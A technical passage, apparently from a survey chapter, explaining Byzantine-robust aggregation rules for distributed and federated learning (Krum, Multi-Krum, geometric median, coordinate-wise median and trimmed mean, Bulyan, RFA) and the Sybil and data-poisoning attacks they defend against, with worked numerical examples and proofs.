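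The server cannot see the workers' data, which also makes false gradients harder to recognise. Su and Xu point out that when each worker holds few examples, honest gradients vary so much by chance that an unusual one is weak evidence of an attack.

### Fake clients

An attacker can send a less conspicuous vector if it gains more weight in the average. FedAvg weights each client by its number of examples, which the server cannot count. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, note that a client can easily inflate this number by generating more data or copying what it has. To move the average to a chosen target, a client with 1% of the total weight must send a model 100 times as far from the honest average as the target is. If the client claims as many examples as all the others together, its model only has to be twice as far away as the target.

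The attacker can also join many times under different names. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack and each false identity a Sybil. It has no real counterpart in a data centre, where the operator installs the machines and knows how many there are.

Fung and colleagues demonstrated the attack with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one handwritten digit. They added Sybils whose images of the digit 1 were labelled 7. With one Sybil, the final model classified 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and with two Sybils 96.2%. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Because only one honest client held any 1s, two Sybils could outweigh it without exaggerating their updates. A digit that many honest clients hold would take more Sybils to corrupt, but an attacker can easily add them. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), free Android emulators let one computer imitate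 many clients.

Sybils also undermine the rules meant to replace averaging, since these rules typically need an honest majority. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* by training a model to predict deaths in hospital, using real patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals. Three robust rules withstood a minority of Sybils, but all three failed when half the participants were Sybils that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

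Fung and colleagues proposed giving less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another too closely, reasoning that Sybils share a goal while honest clients have different data. In the hospital experiment, this defence stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed once the attacker varied the updates.

Tertulino and colleagues instead required each hospital to hold a credential from an authority, such as a licensing board. The check kept out every unauthorised participant, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the identities were Sybils. The check could not stop a licensed hospital from reversing the outcomes in its own data. Checking credentials and then applying a robust rule dealt with both problems.

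In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) described Google's production system for phones, which keeps participants anonymous and so cannot check who they are. The system uses an Android security feature to check that the device and the app are genuine, which makes emulated phones harder to use. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not stop "content farms", where people operate large numbers of real, unmodified phones to steer a model.

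### Poisoned data as a false update

The workers at a content farm can feed false data to the training software without modifying it, which is called data poisoning. The server still receives one vector from each phone. Since a Byzantine client can by definition send any vector, data poisoning is a special case of sending a bad update. A rule that tolerates f Byzantine clients therefore also tolerates f clients with poisoned data, provided its other assumptions hold.

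Poisoned data may not be able to do everything that a false update can. For the one-parameter model that predicts y as wx, an example with x = 1 has the gradient 2(w − y), so an attacker can produce any gradient by choosing the label y. At w = 1, the label −49 gives a gradient of 100. But that example's gradient changes as w moves, whereas an attacker who writes their own updates can choose a new vector every round.

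Avent and colleagues conjectured that attackers can do more by controlling the updates directly than by poisoning data. They took the experiments in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) as a sign of this, especially when clients rarely take part. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that this advantage disappears in some systems. They studied federated learning in which each user also keeps a personal model, the losses are convex, and a user who supplies enough data is sure to get the personal model that those data describe. If an attacker can steer the shared model to some target with false gradients that converge, then a fixed poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not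 convex.

Poisoned data are also harder to expose. Avent and colleagues suggested that cryptographic proofs or secure hardware might one day certify that a client computed its update correctly. But as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, a poisoner can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it performed every step as instructed. It can also claim that its labels are its honest opinion when the task is a matter of judgement, such as deciding which posts are abusive. Corrupting data also takes less skill than rewriting an app, so many more clients may be able to do it, and the server has to include all of them in f.

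## The first robust aggregation rules, 2017 and 2018

The server cannot cope with f such clients by averaging the vectors or by using any other fixed weighting. Between March 2017 and March 2018, researchers published the replacements that most later work built on. These replacements, called robust aggregation rules, take the n vectors and return one that stays near the honest mean even if up to f of the inputs are false.

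### Seven numbers, two of them false

A model with one parameter is enough to show how most of these rules work. Suppose seven workers each send a gradient, which for this model is a single number. The five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02. Two Byzantine workers both send −10. The mean of all seven is −2.13, so a server that averages the gradients moves the parameter the wrong way.

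The median is the middle value of the sorted list −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, which is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the two false values were minus a million. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 2, it drops both false values along with 1.1 and 1.4, and the remaining three have a mean of 0.87.

Both answers are slightly low because two false values at the bottom shift the middle of the list downwards, but the attackers cannot push either answer outside the range of the honest values. There are only f false values, so if one remains after trimming, the f values dropped from the top must include at least one honest value. That honest value is at or above the remaining false value, and by the same argument at least one honest value is at or below it. The median has the same protection whenever n > 2f.

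This argument relies on sorting, and vectors with several entries have no natural order. The rules differ mainly in how they get around that.

### Krum

The server could pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two that collude. The sum of squared distances to a set of vectors is smallest at their mean, so the server picks the vector nearest the mean. One attacker can send a vector distant enough to move the mean to a point the attackers have chosen, and the other can send that point as its own vector.

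In the seven-value example, suppose two attackers want the server to use −10. The first sends −65.1 and the second sends −10, so the seven values add up to −70 and their mean is −10. The sum of squared distances from −10 to the other values is about 3,643. The lowest sum for any honest value is 4,445, for 0.7, so the server picks −10. A lone attacker cannot do this, because a distant vector moves the mean only 1/n of the way towards itself and so remains far from the mean.

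Another option is to examine every group of n − f vectors and use only the most compact one. Distant vectors then have no influence, but the number of groups grows rapidly. Seven workers with f = 2 give 21 groups, while 100 workers with f = 20 give more than 10²⁰.

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. The server does the following in each round:

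1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest distances to other vectors. The sum is that vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the gradient and ignores the rest.

With n = 7 and f = 2, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three nearest other values. For 0.9, these are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, at squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, so its score is 0.09. The scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.4 are 0.11, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.50. Each −10 is at distance zero from the other −10, but its next two neighbours are honest values more than ten units away, so its score is 233. Krum therefore selects 0.9, which has the lowest score. It also selects 0.9 when the colluders send −65.1 and −10, because −65.1 is not among the three nearest neighbours of any other value.

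This works because each score counts only the n − f − 2 nearest of the other vectors and leaves out the f + 1 most distant. At most f of those left out are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and every vector that counts towards an honest worker's score is at least as near as that honest one. The attackers therefore cannot inflate the honest scores by much. To be selected, a false vector needs a score at least as low as the honest ones. There are too few attackers to supply all its neighbours, so it must also lie close to honest vectors. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to 48 Byzantine workers out of 100.

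With n workers and a model with d parameters, Krum takes time proportional to n²(d + log n), roughly n times as long as averaging. This is practical for large models because the time grows only linearly with d. An earlier method for reaching Byzantine agreement on vectors needed time proportional to nᵈ, which is impractical even for a model with a few dozen parameters.

### How small the noise must be

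Blanchard and colleagues also had to define success for a rule whose output may be a false vector. Their definition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, has two parts. If F is the server's chosen vector and E[F] its expected value, then

E[F] · ∇f(w) ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖∇f(w)‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees. On average, then, the step still points downhill. The second part limits how large F can be, by bounding the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ in terms of the honest gradients.

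Krum meets this definition if the noise in the honest gradients is small beside the true gradient. As before, let σ² be the expected squared length of an honest worker's error. The condition is

c · σ < ‖∇f(w)‖, where c² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

This condition is hard to meet. For seven workers with f = 2, c is about 7.3, so the typical error must be less than a seventh of the gradient's length. The honest values in the example violate the condition because their standard deviation is about a quarter of their mean. Krum still chooses a good value, 0.9, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

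With 100 workers and f = 20, c is about 36. Larger minibatches reduce each worker's error, but only with the square root of their size. If each worker's error is equal in length to the gradient, the minibatches would have to be about 1,300 times larger to satisfy the condition.

The noise also matters more as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that training reaches a region where ‖∇f(w)‖ is at most about cσ, and they left open whether c could be made smaller. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can bias the server's choice without standing out from the noise, and later attacks exploited this.

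With Krum, the server uses one worker's gradient and discards the other n − 1, so the variance of the noise stays at σ² instead of falling to σ²/n. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), this can slow training by a factor of up to n when all the workers are honest.

The conference version of the Krum paper, by Blanchard and colleagues, added experiments on MNIST and a small spam dataset, and the loss of accuracy worried its reviewers. One noted that Krum lagged far behind averaging without Byzantine workers, and that its advantage appeared only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. This reviewer could not think of a realistic case for using Krum and kept a negative vote. The objection is fair if the concern is rare hardware faults, but much weaker if the concern is a deliberate attacker, who needs only one worker to control the average.

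Another reviewer pointed out that one experiment measured the error after 500 rounds with minibatches of 100 examples, or 50,000 examples in all. This is less than one pass over the MNIST training images, so the comparison is weak evidence of the accuracy each method would eventually reach.

### Multi-Krum, from a suggestion to a worst-case bound

As a remedy, Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum m times, removing the selected vector each time, and averaging the m selections. This multiplies the computation by m. They also mentioned a faster version, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, but they left open whether it was resilient. "Multi-Krum" now generally refers to this faster version.

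On the seven values, Multi-Krum with m = 3 averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and returns 1.0. With m = n − f = 5, it averages all five honest values and returns their mean, 1.02. The example favours Multi-Krum because the false values are far from the honest ones. If they lay among the honest values, some of them could enter the average.

Blanchard and colleagues set m to n − f in their experiments. A reviewer objected that the server would not know f, and asked for tests with other values of m. The objection also applies to ordinary Krum, whose score depends on f.

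The first proof for Multi-Krum came in 2019, with a software framework called AggregaThor. *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR* shows that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for any m up to n − f − 2, under a similar condition on the noise. This holds because each of the m selected vectors lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, and an average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone. The same proofs put Multi-Krum's speed without attackers at about √(m/n) times that of averaging, which is 94% with 100 workers, f = 10 and m = 88.

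Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, reanalysed Multi-Krum by a stricter standard. They define a robustness coefficient κ\* for any aggregation rule. For any n vectors and any group of n − f of them that might be the honest ones, they divide the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean by the group's variance, which is the average squared distance of its members from that mean. The coefficient κ\* is the largest value this ratio can reach, and a smaller κ\* is better.

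In the seven-value example, the honest variance is 0.054. The ratio is about 185 for the plain mean, 0.44 for the trimmed mean, and 0.27 for both the median and Krum. These ratios are for one set of values, whereas κ\* covers the worst possible set. Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ\* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, which is 0.67 for seven workers with f = 2. No rule can be robust unless n > 2f.

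For 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas give these bounds:

| | κ\* is at least | κ\* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

Multi-Krum's upper bound is never worse than Krum's, and with these numbers it starts to improve once the server averages at least 39 vectors. This agrees with practitioners' usual preference for Multi-Krum. However, the two ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust.

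Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first for this worst-case measure, but the 2019 proof had already established the older kind of resilience. The new result is stronger in that it needs no condition on the noise and assumes nothing about the distribution of the honest vectors, because κ\* compares the error with their actual variance.

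They also score each vector against n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in the 2017 definition, which changes Krum's choice on the seven values from 0.9 to 1.0. Their upper bounds hold whenever n > 2f, so this version does not need the slightly stricter condition 2f + 2 < n. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether that condition was tight.

### The geometric median of batch means

Chen, Su and Xu instead used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of vectors. Every vector pulls on this point equally hard, however far away it is, whereas the mean minimizes the total squared distance, so more distant vectors pull on it harder. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is 0.9 for the seven values.

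Chen, Su and Xu state its robustness as a simple bound. Suppose that all but a fraction a of the vectors lie within a distance r of the true gradient, where a is less than one half. Then the geometric median lies within

r · 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

of the true gradient, wherever the remaining vectors are. If a quarter of the vectors are false, the result is at most 3r away. With 45% false the limit is 11r, and it grows without bound as the fraction approaches one half.

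To recover some of the benefit of averaging, the server divides the n workers into k equal batches, averages the gradients in each batch, and takes the geometric median of the k means. With k = 1 this is the plain average, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the individual gradients. The seven workers in the example can be divided equally only in these two ways.

One Byzantine worker can spoil the mean of its batch, so the number of batches, k, must be somewhat more than 2f, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. Suppose 100 workers form 20 batches of five. Averaging divides the variance of the noise in each honest batch by five, but ten Byzantine workers in different batches can spoil half the means. Without batches, it would take 50 Byzantine workers to spoil half the vectors.

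The theorem that Chen, Su and Xu proved concerns the final model, not the direction of each step. Let m again be the total number of examples, divided equally among the workers, and suppose that each worker computes its gradient on all its own data in every round. If the loss is strongly convex, then after a number of rounds proportional to log m, the distance between w and the best possible parameters is of the order of

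√(df/m)

for f ≥ 1. Without attackers, and with all the data on one machine, the best achievable error is of the order of √(d/m). Byzantine workers therefore increase the error by a factor of at most about √f. With nine of them the error is up to three times as large, as if the server had only a ninth of the data. Chen, Su and Xu suspected that a better algorithm or analysis might remove this factor.

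The theorem also requires each batch to hold more examples than the model has parameters, by a factor that grows with log(m/k). This is reasonable for a small statistical model, and pooling workers into batches makes it easier to satisfy when each worker has little data. The requirement rules out most neural networks, which the theorem would not cover anyway because their losses are not strongly convex.

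The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server has to approximate it. The approximation error can grow with the length of the longest input, which an attacker controls. Chen, Su and Xu therefore have the server first discard any batch mean that is too long. The computation takes time proportional to nd + fd · log³ m. Unlike Krum's running time, this does not grow with the square of the number of workers.

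### Medians and trimmed means, one coordinate at a time

Vectors have no natural order, and the simplest way around this is to treat each entry as a separate list of n numbers. Yin, Chen and colleagues studied the two obvious rules of this kind in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of each entry across the workers. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. The result need not resemble any vector that a worker sent, since different entries can come from different workers.

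Both rules need little computation, because the server sorts n numbers for each of d coordinates, which takes time proportional to d · n log n, and never compares whole vectors. The seven-value calculation shows what happens in one coordinate, including the guarantee that the result stays within the range of the honest values.

Yin and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy this protection costs. As they point out, a server that always returns zero is perfectly immune to Byzantine workers and learns nothing. Suppose each worker holds s = m/n examples. They proved that for strongly convex losses no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

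f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns).

The second term is the ordinary statistical error with ns examples. The first is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine multiplied by 1/√s, the typical noise in a single worker's gradient. False vectors within that noise are hard to distinguish from honest ones, so even the best rule cannot remove their influence entirely.

The next table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d. The last column uses n = 100, s = 100 and f = 4 to show the relative sizes of the terms.

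| Rule | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of batch means | √(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) | 0.030 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns) + 1/s | 0.024 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns) | 0.014 |
| Best possible | f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns) | 0.014 |

The first row gives Chen, Su and Xu's result in the same notation. It contains the square root of the Byzantine fraction, while the other rows contain the fraction itself. The difference is large when attackers are few. If 4% of the workers are Byzantine, the square root is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.04.

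The median's extra term, 1/s, arises because the median and the mean of a lopsided distribution differ, even when every worker is honest. When a worker averages over more examples, its gradient is distributed more symmetrically around the true one, and the gap shrinks. The term is harmless if each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. Training on phones often involves more workers than examples per worker, so the trimmed mean has the better guarantee there.

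The proof for the trimmed mean assumes that extremely large gradient entries are very rare, whereas the proof for the median needs only bounded variance and bounded skewness. The trimmed mean also requires the server to choose how many values to drop from each end. Dropping fewer than f can leave extreme Byzantine values in the average, and dropping many more than f wastes honest data. The server can compute the median without knowing f.

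Neither theorem guarantees much for large networks. The median's theorem requires several times as many workers as parameters, and the trimmed mean's error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d. Yin and colleagues acknowledged that the dependence on d might not be the best possible and left that question open.

They tested the rules on MNIST, divided at random among 40 machines. The Byzantine machines trained normally but with false labels, replacing each digit y by 9 − y. With 5% of the machines Byzantine, which is just two of them, a simple linear classifier reached these accuracies:

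| Setting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean, no Byzantine machines | 88.0% |
| Plain mean | 76.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 87.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 86.9% |

With the plain mean, two machines sending gradients of ordinary size lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the robust rules recovered nearly all of that loss. But these machines mislabelled their data in a fixed way. They did not use the other machines' gradients or adapt to the server's aggregation rule, as a Byzantine worker may.

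Yin and colleagues also applied the median to whole models. Each machine finds the best parameters for its own data and sends them to the server once, and the server takes the median of each coordinate. For quadratic losses, they proved that this single round of communication gives an error of the same order as the median of gradients. This was an early sign that robust rules could work on models as well as gradients, although the proof assumed that every machine's data came from the same distribution.

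### High dimensions and Bulyan

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault identified a weakness of distance-based rules. A proof that training converges does not guarantee a good model, because the loss of a deep network has many points where the gradient is zero, some of which give poor models. In high dimensions, an attacker can steer training towards one of these poor models while still looking honest.

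An attacker has room to change one coordinate by a large amount because squared distances add up over all coordinates. Suppose the honest gradients have independent noise of typical size u in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two of them is then about 2du². An attacker who knows the honest mean can send that mean with a single coordinate changed by v. The squared distance from this false vector to an honest one is about du² + v². The false vector is therefore as close to the honest vectors as they are to one another even if v is as large as u√d.

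With a million parameters, √d is 1,000. The attacker can shift one parameter's gradient by a thousand times its normal noise, and Krum may still select the vector because the change does not stand out in the total distance. If it does, the full change goes into the model. The attacker can repeat this in every round, pushing the same parameter in the same direction.

Bulyan, the remedy proposed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, combines a distance-based rule with a coordinate-wise one:

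1. The server runs a rule such as Krum on the vectors, moves the selected vector to a separate set, and repeats with the remaining vectors until the set contains n − 2f.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the values in this set and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

Bulyan's first step removes vectors that are far from the others as a whole. The second handles vectors that look normal overall but have one extreme entry, since that entry will be far from the median of its coordinate. At most f of the n − 2f selected vectors are false, and Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that honest values have a clear majority in every coordinate.

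Bulyan reduces the error an attacker can cause in each parameter's gradient from the order of u√d to the order of u, so the error is no longer much larger than the ordinary disagreement between honest workers. *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR* calls this strong Byzantine resilience. Weak Byzantine resilience guarantees only that training converges.

Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum, at most 24 out of 100 compared with 48. With f = 2 it needs at least 11 workers, so it cannot run on the seven-value example. Its computation is of the same order as Krum's, n²d, because the server can reuse the distances between vectors.

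In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack that exploited this leeway severely damaged training under the earlier rules. With Bulyan, training converged about as well as it would have with only the honest gradients, although it needed somewhat larger minibatches. The AggregaThor framework later ran Multi-Krum inside Bulyan, which lets the server average more vectors. Without attackers, this combination is predicted to run at √((n − 2f − 2)/n) times the speed of averaging, or 88% for 100 workers with f = 10.

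The coordinate-wise rules of Yin and colleagues, which appeared twelve days after Bulyan, also keep each coordinate within the range of the honest workers' values, and they require only n > 2f. Bulyan requires more workers because it also checks whole vectors, which the coordinate-wise rules do not do.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

Despite their differences, these results rest on much the same picture of training:

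- Honest workers' data are independent samples from one distribution. Blanchard and colleagues let each worker draw fresh samples in every round, while Chen, Su and Xu and Yin and colleagues give each worker a fixed set of equal size. In both cases honest gradients differ only by chance, which is why a vector far from the others is suspicious.
- Every worker takes part in every round, and the server waits for all of them.
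- Each worker sends one gradient per round, computed at the w that the server has just sent. The one-round method of Yin and colleagues is the exception.
- The server knows f, or at least an upper bound on it. The coordinate-wise median can run without this number, but its guarantee still fails if too many workers are Byzantine.

The server also has to receive each worker's vector separately, because it cannot sort or compare the vectors if it receives only their sum.

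The second assumption does not allow for an honest worker that is offline. Blanchard and colleagues have the server replace a missing vector with zero. Chen, Su and Xu let the server substitute any value, reasoning that a worker that fails to answer must be faulty. Either way, every honest worker that drops out counts toward f, the number of attackers the rule is designed to tolerate.

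## Why the rules could be moved to federated learning, and which defences could not

Training on phones violates most of these assumptions. The convergence proofs need them, but a server can run the rules without them. Krum or a trimmed mean takes n vectors of equal length and returns one. A FedAvg server already averages n vectors of equal length into one, so a robust rule can replace the average.

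### What the server has to supply

If all clients count equally, a FedAvg server takes the step

w ← w + (1/n) · [Δ₁ + … + Δₙ],

where Δᵢ is the change in client i's model. The robust version is

w ← w + A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ),

where A is any robust rule. The server must receive the vectors separately, and for most rules it needs an upper bound on f. It does not need to see the training data or decide which client holds which examples, and the clients run the same software as before. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, call this algorithm FedRo and add a server learning rate that scales the step.

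With one local step, FedRo is exactly robust distributed SGD, because each honest client's change is −ηgᵢ. Multiplying all the inputs by −η multiplies the output of Krum, the trimmed mean or either kind of median by −η, so the server takes the step w ← w − η · A(g₁, …, gₙ). The same algebra connects FedSGD to FedAvg.

Adding the same vector to every input also adds it to the output. The server can therefore apply these rules to either the clients' models or their changes with the same result, except in details such as how it treats missing clients. Blanchard and colleagues replaced a missing gradient with zero. If the server did this with models instead of changes, it would treat a missing client as having sent a model with every parameter set to zero, rather than an unchanged model.

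FedAvg also weights clients by their number of examples, while most robust rules weight every client equally. Under these rules, a user with 75 posts counts as much as one with 9,000, so training minimises a different loss. However, a client cannot gain influence by overstating its number of examples.

The rules also require less computation in federated learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who developed DRACO, objected that computing a geometric median can take far longer than computing the gradients. In distributed SGD, the server has to run the rule after every step. If FedAvg clients take 300 local steps per round, the server runs it once instead of 300 times.

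### A guarantee for any n vectors

The guarantee has to move along with the rule. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, stated one that does. A rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every group S of n − f of them,

‖A(w₁, …, wₙ) − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖wᵢ − mean(S)‖² over the members of S).

The left side is the rule's squared error, and the average on the right is the variance of the group S. The coefficient κ depends on the rule, n and f, but not on the vectors. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every possible S. The κ\* of Bareilles and colleagues is the smallest κ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality.

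In the earlier example with seven gradients, the five honest values have a mean of 1.02 and an average squared distance from it of 0.054. For the trimmed mean with n = 7 and f = 2, κ = 6.67 is enough, so its output is at most √(6.67 × 0.054) = 0.60 away from 1.02, whatever the two attackers send. In the example it was 0.15 away.

Allouah and colleagues proved the inequality for four standard rules. The table gives the resulting values for 100 clients, where r = f/(n − 2f).

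| Rule | κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.06 | 6.75 | 18 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

For the trimmed mean, κ falls towards zero as attackers become rarer, because the rule then averages nearly all the vectors. For Krum, κ stays above 6 because the rule returns a single client's vector even when every client is honest. None of these values depends on the number of parameters, d, which appeared in earlier bounds for the coordinate-wise rules.

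The short proof for Krum uses only distances. It concerns a slightly adapted version in which a vector's score is the sum of squared distances to its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. Let V be the sum of squared distances from the members of S to their mean.

1. If each member of S adds up its squared distances to all of S, the average total is 2V. At least one member therefore has a score of 2V or less, and so does the vector that Krum selects, because Krum selects the lowest score.
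2. The selected vector has n − f nearest vectors, and S has n − f members. Since there are only n vectors in all, at least n − 2f belong to both groups.
3. For each vector in both groups, the squared distance from the selected vector to mean(S) is at most twice its squared distance to that vector, plus twice that vector's squared distance to mean(S). Adding these up gives (n − 2f) · (error)² ≤ 2 · 2V + 2V = 6V.

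Dividing by n − 2f gives κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which equals 6(1 + r). The proof doesn't use a loss, a learning rate or a probability distribution, so it also holds for vectors that clients produced by training for an hour on unusual data.

An example gives the lower limit. Suppose the server receives five zeros and two ones, with f = 2. If the five zeros are the honest group, their spread is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest group might instead be three of the zeros and both ones, which have a mean of 0.4 and an average squared distance from it of 0.24. The output 0 then has a squared error of 0.16, which is two-thirds of 0.24, and r is also two-thirds. No function of the seven numbers can do better in both cases.

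### The size of the error does not carry over

κ stays the same when clients send model changes instead of gradients, but the spread of the honest vectors, which κ multiplies, does not. In the proofs for distributed SGD, honest vectors differ only by chance, and larger minibatches bring them closer together. In federated learning, they also differ because clients hold different data, and local steps let the clients' models move further apart.

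The earlier example with the losses w²/2 and 3(w − 4)²/2 shows what an attacker gains when honest clients have different losses. Suppose one Byzantine client joins the two honest ones, the server uses the median of the three changes, and the model is at w = 3, the minimum of the average honest loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one local step, the honest clients send −0.3 and +0.3. The attacker can make the median any value between these two by sending that value. After two local steps, the honest changes are −0.57 and +0.51, which gives the attacker a wider range. If both honest clients had the same loss, they would send zero at its minimum, and the median would be zero whatever the attacker sent.

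The range is wider partly just because two steps can move further than one. Whatever the cause, the guarantee still holds, but it allows an error that it would not allow in distributed SGD with identical data.

### Federated researchers take up the rules

Chen, Su and Xu made the first move to federated learning in 2017, mostly by relabelling the parameter server as the cloud and the workers as data owners' devices. They decided against having each device fit its own model and send it once, because this requires many more examples per device than the model has parameters. They also rejected ordinary SGD because it required too much communication. In their algorithm, each device sends one gradient per round, computed on all its data, which makes it a robust form of FedSGD. They noted that the algorithm requires only small changes to existing code.

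They acknowledged that their version of federated learning was simple. They spread the examples evenly over the devices and left uneven data and phones that join and drop out to future work.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *SLSGD*, applied a robust rule to models after several local steps, and believed they were the first to study the robustness of this kind of training. The server takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean of the clients' models and moves only part of the way towards it:

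w ← (1 − α)w + α · (trimmed mean of the clients' models).

With α = 1 and no trimming, this is FedAvg. Trimming limits the influence of false models, and a smaller α dampens the remaining error.

They tested trimming on CIFAR-10, dividing the images among 100 devices and selecting ten per round. Two or four of the ten trained on false labels, with each label y replaced by 9 − y. Plain averaging failed badly. With trimming, training converged even when four of the ten clients were poisoned, though more slowly than without an attack. It slowed much more when each device held at most five of the ten kinds of image, because honest models then differed more and the poisoned ones were harder to tell from them. When nobody attacked, trimming slowed training slightly.

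Their convergence theorem allows for non-IID data but guarantees less than the experiments suggest. Its error term includes a factor of n(n + f)/(n − 2f)², where n is the number of selected clients and f is the number of values the server trims from each end. With ten selected clients, this factor is 3.3 for two attackers and 35 for four. It multiplies the largest squared distance between any local model and the optimum during training. Since the starting point is included in that maximum, the bound does not guarantee that the final model is better than the initial one. It does limit the error that attackers can cause, which is unlimited under plain averaging.

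Xie and colleagues also pointed out that gradients shrink to zero at a minimum of the loss, while models do not. Subtracting the server's model w from each client's model removes most of this difference, but honest clients with different data still send non-zero changes at the minimum, as in the example above.

### The geometric median without seeing the models

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used the geometric median of the clients' models. They wanted it to work with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn an average but not the individual models. The geometric median is not an average, so they approached it through a series of weighted averages. Their algorithm, RFA, repeats these steps:

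1. The server sends its current estimate z to the selected clients.
2. Client i divides its usual FedAvg weight by the distance ‖z − wᵢ‖ between the estimate and its own model. A tiny minimum distance prevents division by zero.
3. Secure aggregation returns the average of the models with these new weights, which becomes the next z.

This is a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, a classical method for finding geometric medians. Clients far from the estimate lose weight, which moves the estimate away from them and reduces their weight further. For the seven values, starting from the plain mean and with equal initial weights, three passes give:

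| Pass | Estimate before | Combined weight of the two false values | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.13 | 14% | −0.51 |
| 2 | −0.51 | 6% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.69 |

The exact geometric median is 0.9. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes gave a good approximation. They used three, so each round needs three times as much communication as FedAvg. The server does not need to know f.

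RFA relies on every client computing its weight correctly and keeping the same model throughout the round. It can tolerate a client that sends a poisoned model, but if the client also lies about its weight, it can again set the average to any value. Pillutla and colleagues note that no rule built only from a finite number of secure averages can withstand fully Byzantine clients. They therefore claim protection against poisoned data and poisoned models, but not against clients that cheat during aggregation. A server that sees every model can compute the geometric median itself, without trusting the clients' weights.

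The guarantee that Pillutla and colleagues give for a single round is one result that moved to federated learning unchanged. Chen, Su and Xu had bounded how far the geometric median can be from the true gradient, relative to the furthest honest gradient. Pillutla and colleagues used the same bound, replacing gradients with models and the true gradient with the best parameters. If corrupted clients hold a quarter of the total weight, the new model is at most three times as far from the optimum as the furthest honest model. Their proof that training converges is much narrower, covering only least-squares problems in which every device draws its data from the same distribution.

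The experiments used handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and the lines of 628 Shakespearean roles, with one writer or role per device. In one attack, corrupted devices trained on photographic negatives or reversed text. RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model but had no clear advantage with either neural network, and FedAvg did somewhat better on the convolutional network. In the other attack, corrupted devices sent models chosen to flip the sign of the average. FedAvg usually diverged. RFA still converged with a quarter of the devices corrupted, except in a few runs where the server selected only 10 or 50 devices per round.

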